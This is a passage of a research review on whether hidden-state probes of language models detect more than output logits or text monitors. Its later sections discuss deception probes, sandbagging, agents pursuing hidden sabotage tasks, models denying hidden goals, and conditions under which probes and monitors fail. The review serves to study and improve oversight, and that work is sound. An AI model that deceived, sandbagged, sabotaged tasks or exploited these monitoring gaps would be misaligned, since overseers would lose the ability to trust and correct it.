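A high AUROC on the logic task may not mean that the model checked the logic, because some invalid conclusions may sound odd even without the premises. To test this, Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on states from prompts without the premises. Its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Replacing the premises with those of another problem gave 0.828. Much of the signal therefore comes from the conclusion alone.

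The size of this effect depends on the edit. The candidate-only probe reached 0.933 when the invalid conclusion was a negation. It reached only 0.592 when the edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, while the full probe reached 0.915. The role-swap results are much better evidence that the hidden state reflects a comparison with the premises.

The control also shows a weakness in the study's text baselines. The frozen text encoder and the word-overlap measure both scored below the candidate-only probe, so the wording evidently contained more useful information than either baseline extracted. A fine-tuned text model might have scored much closer to the full probe.

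For a stricter test, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other mazes, so the proposed position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500.

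| Task (0.6B model) | Margin | Probe | Share of the probe's lead over chance that the margin also achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 | 83% |
| Maze, 2–3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 | 43% |
| Maze, 4–6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 | 47% |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their conclusion fits the logic task, but the margin accounts for less than half of the signal on the mazes, where the wording cannot help. Absolute scores on the mazes are low, and the paper treats the longer ones as a case where the knowledge is absent. Still, on the short mazes, a probe beats the margin by 0.118, a larger gap than on the logic task.

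### When the model writes its own conclusion

In most studies of correctness, the model writes a free-form answer, and then the answer's appearance can give the label away. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion of each logic problem instead of judging one. Their baseline used ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness. They tested it against a hidden-state probe on new logical structures:

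| Labels | Ten answer features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap with the true conclusion | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language models as judges, strict (4B) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language models as judges, lenient (4B) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The ten features matched the probe on the first set of labels and beat it by about 0.13 on the others. Adding the hidden state to the features brought no improvement. The features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a predictor can recognise without using any logic.

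The keyword labels also partly measure length, because the rule counts shared keywords and a longer answer has more chances to include them. A probe that detects length can then appear to detect correctness, even on new problems labelled by the same rule. The keyword rule marked 15.7% of answers correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5% under their strict standard, so well over half of the answers it marked correct were wrong by that standard.

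This experiment is narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. The models were small and often failed to finish a sentence, and very few of their answers were correct (5.5% of 600 problems would be only 33). The ten features would be much less useful for predicting correctness in a larger model that writes fluent but false answers. The study also didn't test the features on the trivia or mathematics questions behind earlier claims, so it shows how visible features could produce such results but doesn't establish that they did.

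The verification results are also limited because the tasks are synthetic and in English, no model has more than 8 billion parameters, and language models wrote some of the invalid conclusions. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers never changed the hidden states to see whether the answers would change.

### What the exact-answer probe had to beat

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of the claim in their paper's title, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes predicted correctness best at the tokens of the exact answer.

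Their baselines were the mean or minimum logit or probability of the generated tokens, and a score called P(True). To get P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the word "True". This takes a second prompt, so P(True) uses slightly more than a matched baseline would. The study tried each score on the whole response and on the exact answer. The table gives the best output score in the main results for the two instruction-tuned models:

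| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The exact-answer probe outperforms the output scores in every case, by 0.04 to 0.33. But the probe was trained on up to 10,000 labelled examples per dataset, while the output scores had no training. The main comparison also doesn't include a classifier that takes the question and answer as input.

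That omission matters most for WinoBias, where the probe's lead is largest. WinoBias tests for gender stereotypes in how a model works out whom a pronoun refers to. A probe on the last token of the question already reached 0.82 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama, before either model had answered, so much of the signal is about the question. If the models' errors follow stereotypes, a text classifier could learn which sentences cause them, and it would do better still if it also read the answer.

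The way the study located exact answers may also have helped the probe. On open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the response for the reference answer. If they found it, they probed that position. Otherwise they asked a language model to pick out the answer. Correct and incorrect answers therefore tended to go through different procedures. If the search stops at "Hartford" but the language model picks out "New Haven, Connecticut", for example, the probe could learn to separate city names from state names. Using the language model for every response would remove this risk, and it would have been feasible, because the researchers found that models could extract answers from their own responses at least 95% of the time.

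Orgad and colleagues made good use of an output baseline when they tested probes on datasets the probes hadn't been trained on. Little of the probes' success remained once the researchers subtracted the AUROC of the minimum logit over the exact answer, except between tasks that need similar skills. Without that subtraction, most probes beat chance, which might suggest a general representation of truth. The researchers concluded that earlier evidence for generalisation may have been overstated.

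They also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, and compared it with greedy decoding, a random choice and a majority vote. For some kinds of error, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The gains were large where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, which is where a majority vote is bound to fail. Choosing the answer with the highest P(True) would have been a better test of whether the hidden state was needed.

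### Ranking answers to the same question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its internal states ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

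The question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" illustrates the measure. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, mostly versions of BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 of 8 |
| Probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
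| P(True) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered three models and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. In every setting, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any of the three output scores. Its average relative improvement over the best output score was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The improvement was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

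A badly placed threshold cannot explain this result. Adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so correcting the kind of offset that Villuri and colleagues found would not help P(True). Comparing answers to the same question also rules out general difficulty as an explanation. In both respects, this result is stronger evidence for hidden knowledge than the error detection results.

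The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. The size of the gap depended heavily on which score they used. P(True) performed best in every setting and accounts for the small gap in Llama. A different wording of the P(True) prompt, or a classifier that combines the three scores, might reduce the gap further. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled examples, which the output scores did not use.

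The study's main comparison also has no answer-text baseline, and the Volvo question shows why one would be useful. Both correct answers share the word "Volvo" with the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly, as the probe does. The researchers removed questions that contained the full reference answer, but this one stayed in because its reference answer was "Volvo Buses". Word overlap would probably help less with questions about authors or record labels, though it could help with questions about spouses, who often share a surname.

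On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probability of the answer is a poor baseline here, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples almost certainly has a low probability. P(True) is the fairer comparison, since a model can rate an answer as correct even if it would rarely generate it.

The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. The probe therefore added 1.4 points over choosing by output probability. The published comparison doesn't include choosing by P(True), the strongest output score.

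The newer results therefore weaken the two claims to different degrees. Much of the lead that Orgad and colleagues report could come from the question, the answer's wording or better use of the output scores, and their baselines cannot distinguish these from hidden knowledge. The threshold explanation does not account for the ranking result of Gekhman and colleagues, but that result still needs to be compared with a fitted output baseline and a text baseline.

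### The probability of an answer in all its wordings

One reason a probe can beat token probabilities is that they measure only one wording of an answer, while a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer. In the Volvo example, "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" had almost none, although both are correct.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes read after an answer mostly track this total probability, which they call the answer's basin mass. For multiple-choice questions, they estimate it from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

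In one experiment, the probe was trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two the model favoured. It was then used to choose answers to new science questions from ARC-Challenge. For Qwen2.5-7B, it chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 79% for a probe trained on pairs with the largest gaps in basin mass. Choosing the answer with the highest mean token log-probability was correct 50% of the time.

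They also trained probes to score correct answers above incorrect ones, using only pairs in which the model gave the incorrect answer a higher probability. On new questions, these probes did worse than the log-probability baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The probes had apparently learned to give higher scores to answers that are unlikely under the model, which is usually a bad rule.

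If a correctness probe mainly measures how strongly the model favours an answer, a good enough output score should match it. The mean log-probability is a weak substitute for basin mass, so the probe's 28-point lead over it doesn't show that the hidden state adds anything. The natural baseline is to choose the option with the highest basin mass. This requires extra runs with the options listed, so it uses more than a matched baseline would, but it would test whether the probe measures anything besides how strongly the model favours an answer.

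### How many logits should the baseline have?

The logit margin uses only two of the model's many logits. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information the others contain. They showed vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image from either hidden states or the logits for the first word of the answer.

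The table gives balanced accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The probes predict the colour of the object in question and the type of noise the researchers added to the image.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Type of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Logits for all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Top logits, as many as the model has layers (30–40) | 0.84 | 0.90 |
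| Five times as many logits | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 |

With two logits, the probe is barely better than chance. (The paper says that noise is highly predictable from the top two logits, but its table doesn't support this.) With a few dozen logits, the probe predicts colour almost as well as a probe on the hidden state. Predicting other facts takes more logits. For the number of background objects, the average error was 1.78 with two logits, 0.84 with roughly 500 to 600, and 0.60 with the hidden state.

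Colour is an easy property to predict because it often appears in the question, as in "Is there a blue sphere?". A baseline given the question would get many colours right without any logits. But the probes also predicted colours, sizes and materials that weren't in the question.

A probe can therefore beat the margin by a wide distance and still find nothing that is missing from the output distribution. There is also a limit to how far a researcher can usefully extend the baseline. The full list of logits is W_U h_L, where W_U is the output matrix and h_L the rescaled final state. A linear classifier with weights v on the logits computes

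v · (W_U h_L) = (W_Uᵀ v) · h_L

which is a linear probe on the final state. If the columns of W_U are linearly independent, every linear probe on that state can take this form. A baseline with the whole vocabulary is then just a final-layer probe under another name.

The number of logits given to the baseline should therefore match the claim. For a claim about what users can see, the baseline should have what the model's interface provides. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated an interface that reveals the top 20 logits for each query, as some commercial ones do. Colour accuracy fell to 0.48 and noise-type accuracy to 0.83, both still well above chance. For a claim that the model's answer conceals what it has computed, the margin is the natural baseline to start with, and a classifier fitted to a few dozen logits is a harder test.

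### Answers supplied in the prompt

In some studies, the model being probed didn't write the answer. The researcher takes a question and an answer from a dataset, runs both through the model and probes its activations. Correct and incorrect answers may then come from different sources, and differences in the text can show which answers are correct.

The creators of *HaluEval* (2023), a popular test set for detecting false answers, generated false answers automatically and used ChatGPT to select the most plausible ones. *UHGEval* (2023) objects that the generating model was given targeted instructions, such as to misunderstand the question, and that the dataset places that model's output beside real text. A probe that seems to detect false answers in this dataset might only be detecting ChatGPT's style.

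*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detection methods on six datasets and argues that such flaws explain much of the field's apparent progress. Its main evidence is a text score that uses no hidden states. The table compares this score with three trained classifiers, using Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a logistic regression on the last token's state at one layer. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, averages states over the response and uses the differences between four upper layers.

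| Predictor | HaluEval | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on token log-probabilities | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, no hidden-state method needs to be impressive to reach 0.96 if a simple text comparison reaches 0.98. But the text score is

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

where r_hal is the false answer, r_ref is the reference answer, and the cosine measures how similar their word weights are. It needs the reference answer, which defines what counts as correct. Suppose we score each answer by its similarity to the reference. A correct answer copied from the reference scores exactly 1, and any answer with different words scores less. The AUROC would be close to 1 on any such dataset, however well the false answers imitated the true ones. (The paper reports only 0.71 on a medical dataset of the same kind,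 so its actual calculation must differ from this simple reading, and the formula doesn't specify how.)

Hussain and Kantarcioglu defend the text score by arguing that the prompt contains both answers. If it does, the probe has access to the reference, and a baseline may use it too. But this depends on how the researcher writes the prompt. *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (2024), for example, treats the true and false answers in HaluEval as separate data points. A probe that sees one answer at a time doesn't have the reference, so the text score isn't a matched baseline for it.

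If the prompt contains both answers, the fair baseline would still be a classifier trained on the whole prompt and not told which answer is the reference. If it contains one answer, the baseline would be a classifier trained on the question, any supporting passage and that answer. Either classifier could show whether false answers have a recognisable style, which the text score cannot do. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also hard to reconcile with the idea that any method that reads the text can easily infer the label.

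A second experiment provides better evidence of a flaw. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so the probe had clearly depended on something about the supplied answers. The paper attributes the whole drop to the flawed prompts, but a model's own mistakes may also be harder to detect than deliberately false answers.

On HaluBench, the two supervised probes have a substantial lead. They score about 0.15 higher than the classifier on token log-probabilities, which is also fitted to labels and is the closest thing to a matched baseline. These results call for caution because the paper reports different figures in different places. DRIFT scores 0.915 in the main results but only 0.804 in a table of transfer results when trained and tested on HaluBench. The paper also describes the text score as near chance on this dataset in a figure,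 while its main table gives 0.77.

The paper treats HaluBench as a test of answers that the model generates freely, but *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes each entry as a passage, a question, an answer and a PASS or FAIL label for that answer. If the probed models read those supplied answers, an AUROC of 0.91 shows that their states help to judge someone else's answer against a passage. That is useful, but it is different from detecting their own errors, and a text model fine-tuned on the same entries might judge the answers equally well.

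RAGTruth, the study's other dataset of this kind, contains responses based on retrieved documents, with labels from human experts. DRIFT scored 0.47 on it and SAPLMA scored 0.46, so neither probe has a clear lead that a better baseline could explain.

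## Comparing a probe with a monitor that reads the same text

A monitor is a system that watches another model for particular behaviour, such as lying to a user, sabotaging a task or helping with a harmful request. A probe can serve as a monitor with little extra compute because the watched model has already computed the hidden states. The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, which may be a classifier trained on transcripts or a language model prompted to look for the behaviour. Researchers call a monitor white-box if it uses the watched model's hidden states or logits, and black-box if it uses only text.

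A capable language model is a hard baseline to beat because it can detect problems that word counts can't, such as a contradiction between an agent's report and its tool log.

### Matching a probe and a text monitor

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The probe's states reflect text that the monitor never read. |
| System prompt | The probe detects an instruction to lie that the monitor cannot see. |
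| Written reasoning | The model writes down its plan, and only the probe has access to it. |
| Labels | The probe learns from thousands of examples, while the monitor has only a prompt. |
| Cost | A tie hides the fact that one method needs far more computation. |

The probe and the monitor don't have to use the same amount of compute, but a paper should state how much each uses. A probe that performs only as well as a large language model may still be the better choice because it uses less compute.

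The system prompt matters because researchers often use it to make the model lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one group of probes detected whether the model had been told to deceive, not whether it had done so. A text monitor could detect the same thing by reading the instructions. If the researcher removes the instructions from the monitor's transcript, the probe gains an advantage that has nothing to do with hidden knowledge.

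Hiding text from a probe is harder than hiding it from a text monitor. A probe that skips the hidden states at the system prompt can still use information from the prompt, because the model computed all its later states with that prompt in context. Running the model again without the prompt would remove the information, but it would also change the states from those the model had when it acted. Giving the text monitor the full context is usually simpler.

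Even when a probe and a monitor are perfectly matched, there is a limit on what the probe can add. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) says that a monitor's input settles a claim if the claim is true of every run of the model that could have produced that input. A monitor that reads both the transcript and the hidden states can outperform a transcript monitor only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. For example, a tool log settles whether an agent deleted a file, but usually not whether it has a hidden goal. Like the data-processing inequality, this limit applies to ideal readers, so a probe can still outperform a text monitor that doesn't use all the information in the text.

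### Deception that shows in the text

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them in settings where the model behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

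Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue for probes because a model's output may look harmless when its reasoning is not. Their headline figures are scores for the probe alone, so they cannot show how often that happened.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) propose a more informative measure, the black-to-white performance boost, which is how much better a monitor performs when it also has the probe's token-by-token readings. This is close to a conditional gain. They describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging". A probe can have a near-perfect standalone score and still give a weak boost, because it adds little where the text already reveals the deception.

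Another way to measure this dependence is to remove the revealing text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tests probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The paper describes such filtering as standard practice for evaluating monitors of a model's output.

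The paper also trains models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it:

| Behaviour | Unfiltered evaluation | Models that never mention the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

This comparison changes the model as well as the text, so the extra training may account for part of the gap. Still, 0.51 is barely better than chance.

We can judge whether the drop reflects a weakness in the probe by applying the same filtering to a text monitor. Suppose that filtering takes a probe from 0.89 to 0.51. If a text monitor trained on the same labels falls from 0.90 to 0.52, the filter removed most of the usable evidence, and the probe did no worse than the monitor. If the monitor falls only to 0.70, the remaining text still held evidence that the probe missed. We should also retrain the probe on filtered examples, because training with the revealing text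 present does little to make a probe pick up subtler evidence.

The drop is therefore a reasonable result of losing information if someone wants a detector that uses little compute and expects the revealing text to be present in deployment, but it is a serious failure if they want to catch behaviour that a model keeps out of its text, regardless of the text monitor's score.

### Harmful requests with the same prompt

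*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compares ways of detecting prompts that ask for information about biological weapons. The comparison meets most of the matching rules. All the detectors read only the prompt, and the probes and trained classifiers learned from the same set of about 70,000 prompts. The text baselines were four smaller models from the same family as the main model.

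The best simple probe computes a score sₜ at every token and keeps a running average:

aₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 aₜ₋₁

The prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches, so a short dangerous passage can raise the score of a long prompt. An average over all tokens would dilute the passage's effect.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean of all tokens | 0.1% | below the smallest text classifier |
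| Running-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% text classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | about the same as the running-average probe |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | about the same as the 25% text classifier |
| Separate text classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | the reference points |

Performance is the area under the curve for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, because a practical filter can flag only a small share of harmless prompts. The compute figures for the two simple probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't publish the model's architecture.

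A probe can match a text classifier that uses perhaps 20 times as much compute, but the larger text classifiers beat the probes, so the result doesn't show that hidden states reveal anything a good reader would miss. The probes in the first two rows use the same hidden states and differ only in how they combine tokens, so the gap between them shows how much depends on the probe's design.

Simple word counts can be enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when the two come from different datasets. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with Naive Bayes, a classifier that counts how often words or short word sequences (n-grams) occur in each class. The probes were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts. Naive Bayes was 84–100% accurate, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

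The probes did much worse on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench, which both contain only harmful requests. These figures therefore depend heavily on the threshold, and an AUROC on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests would be more informative.

A second test gives better evidence that the probes rely on phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe correctly classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased these altered requests, the probe correctly classified 96.0% of them.

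The training data are probably partly responsible too, since a probe could fit them well without distinguishing harmful content from a typical way of phrasing harmful requests. We can't tell from the Naive Bayes comparison whether word counts would fail as badly, because its test prompts come from the training datasets.

In *The Illusion of Intent* (2026), removing the most predictive words reduced the probes' AUROC even more, from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score so far below chance means that the edit reversed the signal instead of erasing it, perhaps because the edit left its own traces in the text.

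Word counts did much worse in a study with a different target. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used probes to correct existing safety classifiers, which label each prompt and response as safe or unsafe. The probe estimates the chance that a verdict conflicts with the policy of the company using the classifier, and the system reverses the verdict if that chance exceeds one half. The table gives the share of missed unsafe items that each version caught, across three classifiers and two datasets.

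| What the predictor reads | Share of missed unsafe items caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier's hidden state | 0.291–0.806 |
| Classifier's confidence score | 0.031–0.699 |
| TF-IDF features of the text | 0.066–0.558 |

The text version used the same labels, data splits and threshold, but scored at least 21.6 points lower than the hidden-state version in every combination. Sandoval and Topcu conclude that the n-gram criticism doesn't apply to their task.

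The gap may overstate the difference in predictive power. A less confident predictor seldom gives an error probability above one half, so it reverses few verdicts even if it ranks them fairly well by their chance of being wrong. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would be fairer. Sandoval and Topcu also used a fixed penalty on large weights for the text version instead of tuning the penalty.

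GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying the policy to the same text. A language model can therefore recover them from the text, and Sandoval and Topcu accept that their probe "recovers no new information about the input". The probe's advantage is that it can check every item without calling a second language model.

### Text inversion in activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. It can answer many more questions than a probe, which makes a fair baseline even more important.

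Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describe a problem they call text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the words near a hidden state and answer from those words, as any reader of the transcript could. About 600,000 of the oracle's roughly one million training examples trained it to identify nearby words.

Suppose the text before a hidden state mentions modular arithmetic, and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The answer may be right, but it doesn't show that the oracle detected any uncertainty in the state.

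To test for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one with information missing. They collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model wrote in both cases, so that only the context behind the hidden states differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions of 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never identified the missing information.

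Text baselines also explained part of the oracle's success on another task. When asked why a model was about to change its approach to a problem, the oracle gave a correct and specific answer about 10% of the time. This fell to about 5% after Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When asked about topics that a Chinese model censors, it sometimes revealed more without hidden states than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), another version of the study, recommends running the oracle without hidden states as a standard check. A text baseline is still needed, because an oracle that relies on text inversion would pass that check.

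Some of the poor results may come from how researchers test oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 at detecting sycophancy because it tended to answer "No" to everything, but its AUROC was 0.83. They conclude that the near-chance results were largely a calibration problem. However, Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only 0.60 in a test with 20 prompts. A bad threshold cannot explain a low AUROC, so the tests evidently differed in other ways too.

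An oracle with one token's states is also a poor match for a reader with the whole transcript, because the oracle's performance depends on how many tokens it covers. On a task about why Qwen3-8B changes its approach, Bauer and colleagues' judge gave the original oracle's answers 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle had only the last token's states. With the last 50 tokens, the score rose to 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B's score when it answered the same question from the full text.

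Oracles do better when the relevant information is not in the text. Jakkli and colleagues added a small "pirate" vector to a model's hidden states, and the oracle detected the change while the output still looked normal to a language model. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, also reports that oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies that researchers had trained into a model but that were not in its input.

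Natural language autoencoders, which translate a hidden state into an English description, need a text control too. Denamganaï found that in all 320 comparisons, a description fitted its own state better than one from another conversation did. But when a second model made one claim in the description false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", the original description fitted better than the altered one only 60% of the time, with an interval that includes 50%. The text of the conversation is enough to check each of these claims, so a text monitor might do much better, but Denamganaï hasn't yet run that comparison.

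### A lie-detection contest

The research group EleutherAI (2026) came to view text monitors favourably after a month-long lie-detection contest. Entrants could use a trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, to examine larger models. White-box entries could also use the larger models' hidden states and logits. EleutherAI's mean AUROC was 0.926 with text alone and 0.945 with internals.

| Dataset and model | Text only | With internals | Difference |
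|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 | +0.011 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 | +0.025 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 | +0.027 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 | −0.018 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 | +0.060 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 | +0.012 |

The white-box entry was the text method with two additions, so comparing them comes close to measuring a conditional gain. For the first addition, EleutherAI showed the model its own conversation, asked whether its reply was honest, and read the logits for "yes" and "no". The second was a linear probe, used only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge found no factual claims to check. The average gain was 0.019, and hidden states therefore account for only part of it.

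Better prompting of the judge made a much bigger difference. The organisers' text judge had a mean AUROC of 0.758. EleutherAI improved on it by 0.168 with a method in which the judge answers the question itself, then lists the claims in the reply and checks them.

A judge can succeed even when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all 120 the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false only for the first 60. Three judges still separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. Whether a judge could answer a question predicted its group even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

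A monitor may legitimately use such knowledge, since the question is part of the transcript. But this raises the score that a probe should beat to support a claim that it detects concealed knowledge, here from 0.5 to 0.82.

EleutherAI's probes also transferred poorly. Each of five linear probes did well on some datasets, but on at least one it gave deceptive examples significantly lower scores than honest ones. Most lies the text judge faced in the contest were false statements of fact, but EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge could assess misleading reports on difficult research.

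### Larger probes against text monitors

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 152,980 examples of honest and false statements, then used the probes to detect sabotage by AI agents. Some agents were told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

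On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of agent tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. On BashArena, the other set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These small differences in AUROC matter more when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did.

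The text monitors read the transcript up to the same step, but not the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the reasoning because future models may not reason in readable text. The probe, however, reads states from the agent's own run, and those states can reflect the instruction for the side task if it is still in context. The text monitor has to infer the side task from the agent's actions.

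The probes also had a large labelled training set, though it consisted mainly of false statements rather than sabotage, while the text monitors had only a prompt. Providers blocked many requests to some of the strongest commercial models, so the comparison may understate what text monitors can do. A fairer baseline would be a language model fine-tuned on the same examples, with the system prompt included. The probes have the advantage of needing orders of magnitude less computation.

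One baseline, the self-report score, does have the agent's full context. It is the agent's logit margin between admitting and denying the behaviour. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected more sabotage than this score for the largest model in each of three families, on both sets of tasks. The probes therefore used information that the raw output score did not capture, though a fitted output score might narrow the gap.

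Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that, in their view, a transcript alone cannot expose. One test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. The probes on every model except the smallest reached AUROCs of at least 0.98. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers and judging whether they were deceptive. A monitor without the same censorship can therefore detect these lies from the text, so the result matters mainly where no such monitor is available.

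Models with hidden goals provide a stronger test. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having a particular goal, which was a lie for one model and true for the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The text determines the hidden states only for a fixed network, so when the label depends on which network wrote the text, the states can contain information that no reader of the transcript could recover.

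Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one. The probe's median was 0.908, but the self-report score reached 0.913 without any training. Access to the model clearly helped in this test, but the model's output probabilities provided most of the benefit.

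## Training the baseline as well as the probe

A baseline can have the same information as a probe and still be at a disadvantage if only the probe is trained. Suppose a probe learns from 800 labelled statements to tell true ones from false ones, while the baseline is the raw entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Both depend on the same prompt, but the probe could be more accurate because it learned from the labels.

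A probe may outperform an untrained baseline only because the probe was trained on the task's labels. To rule out this explanation, the researcher trains the baseline on the same labels as the probe, with the same splits and as much tuning.

How much fitting the baseline helps depends on the measure. Logistic regression on a single score can greatly improve accuracy or log loss, but it can only keep or reverse the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same unless higher scores went with the wrong class. Raising the AUROC further requires several features or a more flexible classifier, which could learn, for example, that both very low and very high entropy go with errors.

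### Unfitted baselines on medical questions

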